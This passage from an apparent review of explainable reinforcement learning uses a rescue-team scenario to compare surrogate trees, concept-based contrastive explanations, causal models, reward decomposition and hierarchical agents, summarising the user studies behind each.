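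People predicted better with the path method than with the template, the sampled states and actions, or no explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times higher, depending on the comparison. The path method and the human expert did not differ significantly, although a study of this size could easily miss a difference.

Preferences followed a different pattern. Participants liked the path explanations more than the template but less than the expert's explanations. They had no significant preference between the path explanations and those from sampled states and actions. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation from sampled states and actions did not match the agent's strategy, yet they rated it at least as highly as the path explanation, reasoning that it could have been true of some other agent.

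The participants also had to mark invented facts and faulty reasoning, but their marks were not significantly related to the actual errors. In the earlier tests, GPT-4 invented facts less often when given the path than when given sampled states and actions or neither, but the medic could not count on noticing the inventions that remained. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers have to prevent such errors at the source. Checking the text automatically is one possible safeguard. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) presents a method that extracts rules from a written explanation and assesses whether they are correct.

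### Summaries for a whole team

A person who works with several learned agents also needs to know which agent will do what, and in which order. Earlier researchers summarised a single agent's policy as a graph of typical situations or as a set of short videos. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises teams in which each agent has its own policy, sees only its immediate surroundings and shares no clock with the others.

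Suppose that the medic works with three engineers, and that a simulated run gives these sequences:

| Agent | Tasks in order |
|---|---|
| Engineer 1 | Clear the rubble, then lift the beam |
| Engineer 2 | Put out the fire, then lift the beam |
| Engineer 3 | Search the basement |

A program merges the sequences into a Hasse diagram, which has a node for each task and an arrow wherever one task came before another. Here, arrows lead from the rubble and the fire to the beam. Engineers 1 and 2 lifted the beam together, so its node lists both. The basement has no arrows because the sequences do not show whether Engineer 3 searched it before or after the others lifted the beam. Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram for a run always keeps each agent's tasks in order and includes all of them.

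The program can use diagrams from many simulated runs to answer three types of question: when agents do a task, why they don't do it under certain conditions, and what they do next. To answer a "when" question, it searches for the shortest set of conditions that separates the points where the task occurs from those where it does not. If the order is unclear, the answer contains the word "may". The medic might read: "Before Engineers 1 and 2 lift the beam, Engineer 1 must clear the rubble and Engineer 2 must put out the fire. Engineer 3 may also have to search the basement."

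The runs don't justify the word "must". Engineer 1 always clears the rubble first, but perhaps only because it is nearer. The engineers might still lift the beam if the medic cleared the rubble, or if nobody did.

The summaries are compact, but each covers only one run. For nine agents with seven tasks, a diagram had an average of 8 nodes, while a method adapted from single-agent summaries needed 534 nodes to cover 100 runs. All 100 runs produced different diagrams. Some answers are also too vague to help. In a warehouse simulation with four agents and 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones.

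In the first of two user studies, 20 participants used summaries to answer questions about which robots did a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task had to come before another. The new summaries showed a table of assignments, a list of ordering rules, and the three most frequent plans. Participants answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with these summaries, compared with 3.1 with the adapted single-agent method. Their ratings of the two kinds of summary differed significantly only on completeness.

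The second study tested the answers to the three types of question with 21 participants. With the new answers, they made more correct predictions on all three types than with the baseline answers, and they rated the new answers higher on all seven scales, including understanding and trust. The uncertain conditions did not slow them down. However, both studies compared one explanation method with another, so they do not show how much the explanations helped compared with no explanation. The participants were also answering survey questions and had no task to coordinate.

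### Right actions, wrong reasons

The main objection to surrogates is that they can match an agent's actions and still misstate its reasons. Suppose the team switches on a lamp in every room it searches, so that in all the recorded runs the unexplored rooms are the dark ones. The engineer's network responds to darkness, but the developers gave the tree only a list of which rooms the team has explored. The tree predicts every recorded move correctly but always explains it as exploration. If a lamp then fails, the engineer goes back to a room that the medic has already searched, which the tree would not predict.

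A surrogate with high fidelity may still miss what makes the original good. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear surrogates came close to a network's outputs but predicted the data less well than the network did. In one game in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, the surrogate tree outperformed the network it was imitating, so it must have been doing something different. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which concerns language models, reports that two models can make similar predictions even when different parts of the input matter to each.

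A fidelity score can also be high for trivial reasons. *ReShap* (2026) had to leave out one type of surrogate for two Atari games because the recorded agent had repeated a single action throughout. A surrogate that always chose that action would have matched the record perfectly. User studies can also miss a surrogate's errors. In the SILVER study, participants worked out which action the tree would choose, so correct answers showed that they could read the tree, but not that the tree matched the network.

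Bastani and colleagues extracted a surrogate tree with 31 nodes from a network that played a simplified version of *Pong*. The tree played perfectly in testing. They then used a verification program and found that the tree's paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not have this fault, so anyone who had used the tree to explain the network would have wrongly warned people about it.

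Bastani and colleagues avoid the objection by letting the tree replace the network. Explanations drawn from the tree are then faithful because the tree controls the agent, and they could also repair the fault by adding a question at the top. Replacing the network can reduce performance only slightly, at least in simulation, where a tree controlling a running robot earned a reward of 4,014 and the network earned 4,189. That tree had 9,757 nodes, however, so its explanations would be faithful but not necessarily understandable.

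Another way to answer the objection would be to prove that the surrogate and the network choose the same action in every possible state. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* distinguishes such a proof from fidelity measured on a sample. The proof would rule out the problem with the lamp, because the tree would have to match the network in dark rooms that the team had already explored. It would still not reveal the agent's goal, since different rewards can produce the same policy. The survey's example of an exact conversion also starts from a collection of decision trees, which is much easier to convert than a neural network.

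Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanations may not represent how the agent actually decides, but argue that an explanation only has to be "faithful enough to be useful". People use rough mental models to explain the behaviour of other people and pets, and they plan successfully around that behaviour. This is close to Dennett's argument, and it has some force here because the medic has to decide where to go, and participants predicted moves better with the path explanations.

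But the reply, like Dennett's argument, is weaker for unfamiliar situations. Zhang and colleagues also tested agents that followed a fixed north-south pattern and ignored victims and rubble. Given sampled states and actions, GPT-4 predicted 65 per cent of these agents' next moves but never identified the intent behind them. A medic with that sort of understanding would predict the agent's moves reasonably well until something new happened, such as a victim calling for help.

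A program could catch some of these failures before giving an explanation. Distillation with DAgger already requires running the network on states it would not have reached by itself. With the same access, the program could mark the east room as explored, run the network again and check whether the engineer still went east. If the engineer did, the program should withhold the sentence about exploring. Zhang and colleagues use a weaker test, which requires only that the tree and the agent choose the same action. The stronger test would still miss some failures, because the changed state may be one that could never occur.

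It also works only if the state contains an entry for "explored". The trees that Zhang and colleagues use need structured inputs like this and cannot work directly on camera images. If the engineer's network maps images directly to actions, someone first has to supply the concepts the medic would use and a way to recognise them.

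## Explaining in the teammate's own concepts

Sreedharan and colleagues start from the user's words and leave the agent's network unchanged. Their method, first posted in 2020, answers only questions about why the agent is not following a particular alternative plan. It needs a list of concepts from the user and a model of the task in which it can try out actions. The task model can be a simulator or a neural network that predicts what each action would lead to, and people don't need to be able to read it.

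Suppose the engineer goes east again and the medic asks why it didn't clear the rubble first. The program treats the alternative in her question as a plan and runs it in the task model. If her plan is at least as good as the engineer's, the engineer can switch to it. Otherwise her plan fails or works less well, and the program has to give her the reason.

### From states to facts

For each concept on the list, developers train a concept classifier, a small model that predicts whether the concept holds in a given state. The training examples are states with and without the concept. The classifier's input can be the state itself or the activations of a layer in the agent's network. Together, the classifiers map a state s to C(s), the set of the medic's concepts that hold in s.

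With these facts, a program can describe the task as a planner would, by giving each action preconditions and a cost. The description is a *local symbolic approximation* if it is correct for the states around the two plans. For each of those states s and every action a, it has to satisfy

C(T(s, a)) = a′(C(s))

cost′(C(s), a) = cost(s, a)

Here T(s, a) is the state that follows in the task model, a′ is the symbolic version of the action, and cost′ is the symbolic version of the cost. The first line means that simulating the action and then translating the result gives the same facts as translating the state and then applying the symbolic action. A third condition describes the goal by the concepts that all nearby goal states share.

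A complete description would contain far more than the medic needs, so the program learns only the missing precondition or extra cost that rules out her plan.

### Striking out candidates

Suppose the rubble supports a beam, so the engineer can't remove it safely and the attempt counts as a failure in the task model. The medic's list has six concepts. Two, "engineer next to the rubble" and "door open", hold in the failing state, so neither can be what is missing. The other four do not hold: "lamp on", "medic in the room", "crowbar in hand" and "prop under the beam".

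The program now looks for similar states in which removing the rubble works. It starts from a state in one of the two plans and takes a limited number of random steps in the task model. A real precondition must hold every time the action succeeds, so the program strikes out any candidate that is absent from a successful state:

| Sampled state | Does removing the rubble work? | Candidates absent there | Candidates left |
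|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Lamp | Medic, crowbar, prop |
| 2 | No | Not used | Medic, crowbar, prop |
| 3 | Yes | Lamp, medic | Crowbar, prop |
| 4 | Yes | Crowbar | Prop |

The answer is "I can't remove the rubble because there is no prop under the beam", and the medic can do something about that.

If she had never listed the prop, the fourth state would have removed the last candidate. An empty list indicates that the vocabulary is too small, so the program can ask her for more concepts, perhaps with a saliency map to show which part of the scene needs a word. But the check depends on which states are sampled. If the program had drawn only the first three, the crowbar would have stayed on the list, and the program would have given the medic a wrong answer instead of asking her for a new word.

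The method treats preconditions as a list of facts that must all be present. To cover other kinds of rule, Sreedharan and colleagues add the negation of each concept, such as "no skull on the left", and allow compound concepts, such as "crowbar or jack in hand". The program names only one missing precondition, even when several are missing, so the medic may put up a prop and find that the engineer still can't clear the rubble.

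### When the other plan costs more

Now suppose that the medic's plan would work but take too long. The engineer's own plan takes 12 minutes. In hers, the engineer would cross the hall and clear rubble in a room that is both dark and flooded. For each step, the program looks for a concept that guarantees a high cost. It does this by finding the *lowest* cost of the action among the sampled states in which the concept holds:

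| Concept | Sampled times for clearing rubble | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Room dark | 4, 6 and 15 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Room flooded | 15, 16 and 18 minutes | 15 minutes |

The flood gives the stronger guarantee. If crossing the hall takes at least 1 minute, the medic's plan takes at least 16 minutes, which is more than 12. The program can tell her, "Clearing rubble in a flooded room takes at least 15 minutes."

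If one concept per step doesn't bring the total above the cost of the agent's plan, the program tries two per step, then three, and so on. If it reaches the whole list without an answer, the vocabulary is again too small. The words "at least" are only as reliable as the sample, since the program may not have sampled a flooded room where the work takes five minutes.

### How sure the program can be

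A candidate can survive the search by luck, especially if it holds almost everywhere. "There is air in the room" will be present every time the engineer removes rubble, but that is hardly evidence of a rule. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore attach a probability to each candidate. Let q be the current probability that a concept is a precondition, and p the share of all states in which the concept holds. When the program finds the concept in a state where the action succeeds, the new probability is

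q / (q + p(1 − q))

A real precondition would certainly be there, whereas an irrelevant concept would be there with probability p. If q starts at 0.5, the probability grows like this:

| Share of states with the concept | After 1 success | After 3 successes | After 100 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 99.95% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The classifiers also make mistakes. In early trials, some failed to detect the true precondition in a successful state, so the search eliminated it and ended with an empty list, as if the vocabulary had been too small. In the version the researchers tested, a missing concept only lowers the candidate's probability, by an amount that depends on its classifier's reliability. The program drops a candidate when its probability falls below 0.01. It can also withhold an explanation whose probability is below a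 set threshold.

### Tests on two games

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the searches on *Montezuma's Revenge* and on two variants of Sokoban. In one variant, the player loses 10 points per push instead of 1 unless they turn on a switch before pushing the box. In the other, the player loses 10 points for each push from certain pink squares.

For *Montezuma's Revenge*, the researchers chose ten concepts for each of two screens. For Sokoban, they asked 13 graduate students to play and then say which concepts mattered. The students named 25 concepts for one variant and 38 for the other, of which the researchers kept 18 and 32. They then doubled every list by adding the negation of each concept. The classifiers were right more than 99 per cent of the time on average.

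The searches found the correct precondition or cost in every case, but for one question about *Montezuma's Revenge* the program gave the correct answer a probability of only 0.511. The precondition was a very common concept, so its presence in successful states was weak evidence that it was required. An appendix gives an average probability of 0.504 for the three questions about that screen and 0.860 for the one question about the other screen. A threshold of 0.6 would have suppressed three of these four correct explanations. The two cost explanations in Sokoban had probabilities above 0.99.

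These tests show that the program can rediscover the rules of a game, but the researchers produced the plans and the alternatives by playing the games themselves, so the tests don't show that it can explain a trained agent.

They then ran two studies with students. In the first, participants compared a concept explanation with a shorter one that gave only the failing action or the cost of each step. For preconditions, 19 out of 20 found the concept explanation more useful. For costs, the main text reports 16 out of 20, but the appendix reports 14. The difference matters because, if people chose at random, 14 or more out of 20 would pick the concept explanation about 6 per cent of the time. Participants rated the explanations they chose as only moderately complete, at 3.5 and 3.2 out of 5.

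In the second study, participants played the Sokoban variant with the switch and had three minutes to finish. Whenever they tried to push the box with the switch off, they saw an explanation and had to start again. For one group the explanation named the missing precondition, and for the other it was a saliency map that highlighted the switch, among other things.

| Explanation | Participants | Average time | Average number of steps |
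|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

Both differences were statistically significant. But the sentence about the precondition nearly told players the rule, while those with the map had to guess it. Participants also played alone, and the explanations were about their own failed moves. The study therefore measured how well people understood the task, not whether they could predict an agent or work with one.

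### Comparing expected consequences

The medic may care less about why her plan would fail than about what will happen if the engineer sticks to its own plan. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) simulate both courses of action to answer that question. Like the method of Sreedharan and colleagues, theirs needs a task model and classifiers for named concepts. It also needs a list of named outcomes, such as "at the goal" or "in a trap", which developers mark as good or bad.

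The program first turns the user's question into a policy. It takes Q(s, a), the future reward that the agent expects from an action, and adds a bonus, B, for the actions that the user proposed:

Q_foil(s, a) = Q(s, a) + B(s, a)

The bonus is large enough that the simulated engineer chooses the proposed action near the current state, and it shrinks as the simulation moves away from that state. If the medic says "clear the rubble first", the simulated engineer clears the rubble and then gradually returns to its usual behaviour. The simulation therefore shows what this engineer would probably do after following her suggestion, rather than what an ideal engineer would do.

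The program simulates both policies for a fixed number of steps, translates the results into concepts and outcomes, and reports the differences. Suppose it predicts the following:

| Policy | Predicted outcomes |
|---|---|
| The engineer's | Passes through smoke, searches the east room, reaches a victim |
| The medic's suggestion | Passes through smoke, opens the west door |

The program leaves out the smoke because both policies lead through it. Its explanation might be, "If I go east, I will search the east room and reach a victim. If I clear the rubble first, I will open the west door instead." The medic can plan around this, and it comes from the engineer's own policy. But the consequence of an action is not necessarily the reason for it. The engineer may reach a victim in the east room even though its network responded only to an open doorway.

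Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people sample explanations from a small grid world with traps, a forest and a monster. Participants preferred explanations of the whole policy to explanations of a single action, and more information to less. The grid was so simple that the next action may have needed no explanation, and the survey recorded only preferences. Sreedharan and colleagues also doubt that developers can always label individual outcomes as good or bad.

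The contrastive format may be less helpful than it seems. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared complete descriptions of a policy with descriptions of how it differed from a policy people already knew. The complete descriptions were generally more effective when they were no longer than the contrastive ones, and no worse when they were longer. People have to keep the other policy in mind to use a contrast. That is probably easier for the medic, because she has just proposed the alternative.

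### Causal models of action

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains an action by the chain of effects that leads from it to the reward. Its main example is an agent trained to play a simplified version of the strategy game *StarCraft II*. A person first draws a graph with nine variables, such as the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks and destroyed enemy units. Each arrow shows that one variable affects another when the agent takes a particular action. While the agent trains, a program uses the agent's experience to fit an equation to each effect.

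A complete explanation would follow the whole chain to the reward. To keep explanations short, the program uses only the first link, which gives the immediate reason for the action, and the last, which gives the goal.

Suppose someone asks why the agent built a supply depot and not barracks. The program works out the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice, and compares them with the present:

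| Variable | Now | If barracks were the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Supply depots | 1 | 3 |
| Barracks | 2 | 2 |
| Allied units | 22 | 22 |

Only the number of depots differs. The program therefore answers that building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. The template leaves out the number three, which seems unfortunate, because a teammate who heard "I'll build barracks once I have three depots" would know when to expect the change.

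Madumal and colleagues tested how often a program could correctly predict the agent's next action from the fitted equations. With the simplest equations, it was right 94.7 per cent of the time in *StarCraft II*, but only 56.9 per cent for a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, and between 68 and 84 per cent in the other four environments.

They then ran a study with 120 people in four groups. Participants watched clips of the *StarCraft II* agent, and those in three of the groups could ask "why" and "why not" questions. All participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one.

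| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal model | 10.90 |
| Causal model with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables that the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Participants given explanations from the causal model scored significantly higher than those given the list of variables or no explanation, but those given the more detailed version did not. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned almost nothing from watching. Participants who asked more questions did not score higher. The explanations had no significant effect on trust.

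This task is closer to what the medic needs than finishing a puzzle, because participants had to predict somebody else's actions. But they had no job of their own, and the clips covered only one agent. The method also requires someone to draw the causal graph in advance, which may be feasible for nine variables in a game but would be much harder for a collapsing building.

### Questioning a simulator with a language model

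A language model could write an explanation without any of this preparation, but it might get the cause wrong. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) studies robots with readable control programs. Even the larger of the language models it used for comparison scored low on recovering the target of an explanation. In *Causal Articulation Theory (CAT)*, Zečević, Dhami and Kersting (2026) argue that programs should instead derive explanations directly from a causal model.

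In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) let the language model run experiments in a simulator before it answers. Their system, AXIS, gives it four commands: add an agent, remove one, make one behave differently, or look up what one was doing. In their example, a user asks why a car changed lanes. The language model removes a second car from the simulation, and the first car stays in its lane. It tries other changes over several rounds and then writes that the first car changed lanes because the second was blocking its path.

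The idea comes from a psychological theory about which causes people mention. If a drunk driver hits a tree, people tend to blame the drinking, because in similar situations a crash depends more on the drinking than on that particular tree. A program could apply the same test to the medic's question by removing the second pile of rubble from the simulation and checking whether the engineer still goes east.

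In ten driving scenarios with five language models, AXIS raised the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7 per cent over the baselines. For four of the models, it also made predictions of a car's goal 23 per cent more accurate. Another language model evaluated the explanations, so the results don't show whether they would help people. The simulated cars used search algorithms rather than trained networks. AXIS also still needs a vocabulary, since the language model can only propose manoeuvres that developers have defined and named, such as "change lane".

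In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, a short account of a doctoral project, Montese (2026) argues that an explanation should be both causal and conversational. It should select the factors that brought about the behaviour and give a concise, relevant and reliable answer to the listener's question. Her approach doesn't need access to the agent's network. A program groups the observed situations into states and counts how often the agent moves from one state to another. People define the desires the agent might have, such as letting a pedestrian cross. The agent's "intention" to fulfil a desire is the probability that it will do so from its present state.

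A low value can mean that the agent is not trying or that it cannot succeed. Montese is therefore developing a second measure, the highest probability the agent could achieve if it chose every action to fulfil that desire. If the engineer's intention to clear the rubble is 0.05 and the highest possible value is 0.90, the engineer could clear the rubble but is doing something else. If both are 0.05, it probably can't clear it. The medic wouldn't wait in either case, but calling the engineer back would make sense only in the first.

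### Who supplies the words

All these methods need someone to name the concepts, outcomes, variables or desires before the first explanation. For Sokoban, Sreedharan and colleagues had to merge overlapping suggestions, discard four they couldn't understand, and write a script to find examples of each remaining concept. They then trained the classifiers on roughly 200 positive examples per concept. The medic can't do this work during a rescue. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest building a shared database of concepts for each field, or using existing object-recognition software for everyday scenes.

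Vision-language models, which process both images and text, may reduce the work. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes iTRACE, a system in which such a model uses sample images to list the features that should matter, such as the position of the next gate and the skier's horizontal speed in a skiing game. The model then writes code to extract these features from images, and a smaller network learns to do the same thing faster. Another program first outlines the objects in each image, because the vision-language model sometimes invents details. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, also treat concepts from a vision-language model as unreliable hints, but they use them to help robots learn, not to explain the robots' behaviour.

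Automatic naming may bring back the vocabulary mismatch, because the words are no longer the medic's own. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes showing people similar examples from the agent's experience instead of using words. This removes the need for labelling, but the medic would have to work out what the examples had in common.

Sreedharan and colleagues warn of a different risk, that explanations built from the user's own concepts can easily feed her confirmation bias. Suppose she suspects that the engineer won't work in the dark. If every sampled state with a prop under the beam also has a lamp on, the search can't separate the two and may return the answer she expected. The probabilities are meant to guard against concepts that survive by chance, but they don't solve this problem because they assume that an irrelevant concept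 is no more common in successful states than elsewhere, which would be false for the lamp. The researchers also treated concepts as independent in their experiments, although they noticed that many of the students' concepts overlapped or meant the same thing.

A better remedy would be to change only the lamp. A program can do this in a simulator that lets it edit individual facts, but random steps through the task may never produce a state in which only the lamp differs.

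### Why the plan fails and why the agent chose

The missing prop explains why clearing the rubble would fail, but it may have nothing to do with why the engineer went east. A network trained to explore first would go east with or without a prop, and might never have responded to the beam. If the medic thinks the missing prop was the engineer's reason, she may put one up and wait for the engineer to clear the rubble, but it could leave again.

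Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are sound only if the agent reasons correctly with the task model, and they warn that people may otherwise trust it more than it deserves. They add that the agent's actual reasoning matters less when a person and an agent are working out a plan together, because the person then needs to know why one plan is better than another. This partly describes the medic's problem. She wanted to know whether to press for clearing the rubble, and the answer about the prop is enough to decide that, but she can't use it to predict what the engineer will do next.

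A program could find that out by changing the state again and rerunning the engineer's policy, this time with the prop in place. Another option is to look inside the network. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) matches human concepts to individual neurons in a trained agent, but a match, like a successful probe, does not show that the network uses the concept.

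The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that explanations from a layer of concepts added to a finished network may not reflect the original model's reasoning either. iTRACE avoids this problem as Bastani and colleagues did, by letting a decision tree choose the actions. But iTRACE's tree is trained from scratch on the named features, so it does not explain the agent that the medic was asking about.

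## Training agents on named subtasks and separate rewards

iTRACE's explanations match its decisions because a readable tree makes those decisions, but developers can get some of this benefit without giving up neural networks. They can train a network so that its choices depend on quantities that people named beforehand, such as the kinds of reward it expects or the subtask it is carrying out. A program can then read its explanation from those quantities, and needs neither a surrogate nor classifiers added after training.

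### One value for each kind of reward

Many learned agents choose the action with the highest Q(s, a), their estimate of future reward. Suppose the engineer's estimate is 9 for continuing to search and 6 for clearing the rubble. The medic could tell from these numbers that the engineer will continue searching, but not which rewards make up each estimate, because training added all the rewards together.

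Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the rewards apart. The developers sort them into named types, and the agent learns a separate value Q_c for each type c. It then takes the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over all types c

With five invented reward types, the engineer's two totals might break down like this:

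| Reward type | Search on | Clear the rubble | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims saved | 14 | 9 | +5 |
| Damage from falling debris | −1 | −5 | +4 |
| Battery used | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| Time spent | −4 | −3 | −1 |
| Open route for the medic | 2 | 8 | −6 |
| Total | 9 | 6 | +3 |

The last column is a *reward difference explanation*. Each positive number is a reason for continuing the search, and each negative number is a reason for clearing the rubble.

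Five reasons are too many for a busy teammate, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which consists of two short lists. A program finds them as follows:

1. Add up the sizes of the negative differences. This gives the disadvantage, d = 6 + 1 = 7.
2. Find the smallest set of positive reasons whose sum is greater than d. Victims alone give 5, which is too little, but victims and debris together give 9. These two reasons form the first list, MSX⁺.
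3. Leave out the smallest reason in MSX⁺ and add up the rest. This gives v = 9 − 4 = 5.
4. Find the smallest set of negative reasons whose total size is greater than v. The medic's route is enough by itself, because 6 is greater than 5. It forms the second list, MSX⁻.

The first list needs every reason on it because the extra victims alone would not have outweighed the medic's route, which is on the second list. A template could turn the two lists into "I'm continuing to search because I expect to save more victims and cause less damage from falling debris, although clearing the rubble would open a route for you." If the medic has another route, she then knows she can let the engineer keep searching.

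This explanation is faithful to the final comparison because the engineer chooses its action by adding up these values. If someone lowered the value for victims under "search on" from 14 to 10, the engineer would clear the rubble. But a neural network produces each value, and the explanation doesn't show why the network predicts that searching will save more victims.

Separate values also help with reward shaping, which in the earlier example made the east room look like the engineer's goal. If the engineer learned the shaping reward as a separate type, the correct value for that type would be −5 whether it went east or stayed. The difference would be zero, so only the victims would appear in the explanation.

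### Learning the separate values correctly

Training each value independently, as an earlier method called HRA does, can make an agent act badly. Juozapaitis and colleagues show this in a small grid world with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure, where reaching the treasure ends the game. The HRA agent, when directly below the treasure, repeatedly walked into a wall until time ran out.

The separate values explain why the agent walked into the wall. The value for treasure was based on the agent collecting the treasure on a later move, and the value for gold was based on it going back for the gold. Taking the treasure would end the game without the gold, whereas walking into the wall seemed to leave both rewards available. The total for walking into the wall therefore included two rewards that the agent was never going to collect together, and the agent collected neither.

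Juozapaitis and colleagues correct this by making every type assume the same next action. In the new state s′, the program first finds a⁺, the action with the highest total value. It then moves each Q_c(s, a) towards

r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺)

where r_c is the reward of type c that the agent has just received. They prove that the values become correct if the agent keeps them in a table and tries every action in every state often enough. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, although in the grid world the network version also came very close to the true values.

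They then used the method on a simulated lunar lander whose reward had eight parts, including fuel costs, a crash penalty and several shaping rewards. When the agent fired its main engine close to the ground, the minimal sufficient explanation consisted mainly of the shaping rewards for speed and for distance from the landing pad, not the crash penalty, as one would expect. Ideally the shaping rewards would cancel out, but evidently they did not. A developer would want to know this, but a teammate would probably learn more from "I'm slowing down to land safely", even though that would misstate which rewards the agent was weighing.

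### What people learned from reward bars

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested whether separate rewards help people who have not studied AI. The agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game. At each decision it had to attack one of four objects, and it gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies suffered damage. It had learned six types of reward. The researchers displayed a bar for each type of reward under each possible attack, 24 bars in all.

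The 124 participants saw the bars, saliency maps, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent made decisions. The researchers gave up to 25 points for each of four basic ideas, such as that the agent maximised its score, and adjusted the result slightly for further insights and mistakes.

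| Comparison of the descriptions | p-value |
|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw bars against everyone who did not | 0.012 |
| Everyone who saw saliency maps against everyone who did not | 0.086 |

People who saw both the bars and the maps gave better descriptions than people who saw neither. The gap was about 23 points, judging by the figures in the longer account of the study, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Neither the bars alone nor the maps alone made a statistically significant difference compared with no explanation.

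The bars also revealed a fault in the agent. It predicted heavy penalties for hitting its allies, even though it seemed never to attack them unless it had no other choice. It had learned its values while still making random exploratory moves, some of which hit allies, and the values still included those penalties. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all of them had seen the bars. The bars accurately showed the agent's calculations, but someone who read them as a forecast would have expected the agent to attack allies when it did not.

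It is less clear that the bars helped people predict the agent. They seemed useful when an enemy tank threatened a friendly city, because the agent unexpectedly ignored such tanks unless it had no other enemy to attack. At one of these decisions, 77 per cent of participants predicted wrongly, and most of those who were right had seen the bars. But at three other decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. No group's accuracy improved over the session.

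People who saw the bars also reported significantly higher mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps. Participants had eight minutes for most decisions, but those with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. The medic couldn't use a display like this during a rescue. A sentence based on the minimal sufficient explanation might suit her better, but this study did not test one.

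Several later projects combine reward decomposition with other kinds of explanation, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends reward decomposition to actor-critic methods, which train one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. It presents the separate values as an aid for designers. They would be a less faithful explanation of such an agent's choices for a teammate, because the network that chooses the action doesn't add them up.

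A total also doesn't show when the rewards will arrive. The 14 points for victims could come from a rescue in the next minute or from a larger one much later, and the medic needs to know which. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) addresses this problem by explaining an action through the sequence of outcomes expected to follow it.

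### A manager and a worker

Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits decisions between two networks. The manager picks from a list of subtasks that people have named, and the worker chooses the moves that carry out the subtask. If the engineer's manager network picks "search the east room", a program can give that subtask as the reason for each step east.

Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues built such an agent, HA², for the cooperative cooking game Overcooked (*Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, 2025). Two cooks share a kitchen, where they put onions in a pot, collect the cooked soup in a dish and serve it. The team receives 20 points per soup. Eleven of the agent's twelve subtasks involve picking up, putting down or serving an onion, a dish or a soup, and the twelfth, "unknown", covers everything else.

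The researchers trained the two networks separately. The worker received a subtask and a map that marked where it could complete it, such as every pot with room for another onion. It earned +1 for completing that subtask and −1 for completing a different one. The manager earned the game's 20 points per soup. A program removed any subtask that was impossible at that moment, such as placing an onion when the agent wasn't holding one.

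In two comparisons, 47 and 24 participants played with HA² and with an agent that had trained with the same kind of partners but had no hierarchy. Teams with HA² scored over 18 per cent more, and participants rated HA² as easier to understand. HA² gave no explanations, so its behaviour may be easier to follow because it works through tasks that people recognise. But participants may also have rated it higher because it played better.

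The name of the subtask would be more useful to the medic than the table of moves. A Search engineer's manager would pick "search the east room", while a Rescue engineer's manager would pick "clear the second pile", even if both workers then stepped east. The explanation is also faithful, because the worker receives the subtask as an input and acts on it. But the manager is another neural network, so if the medic asks why the engineer prefers searching to clearing, she again gets only a table of probabilities, this time for subtasks instead of moves.

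### When the cook should speak

In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Mateus Levi Simões Fernandes and Alberto Sardinha used HA² to test whether hearing about the manager's choices during play helps a human teammate. They used the original workers and a newly trained manager. The kitchen had a long counter in the middle, so players could either walk around it or save time by passing ingredients across.

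In a pilot with eight graduate students, the agent announced its subtask continuously. The manager runs at every time step and often changes its choice, even while the agent's behaviour looks steady, and the students found the stream of messages overwhelming. The researchers therefore wrote four rules for when the agent should speak, in order of priority:

| Rule | When it applies | Example of a message |
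|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The person is on the agent's target square or close to its path | "Excuse me, I want to serve the soup" |
| Critical path | The agent has chosen an essential subtask, such as adding the last onion to a soup | "I'll place the onion in the pot" |
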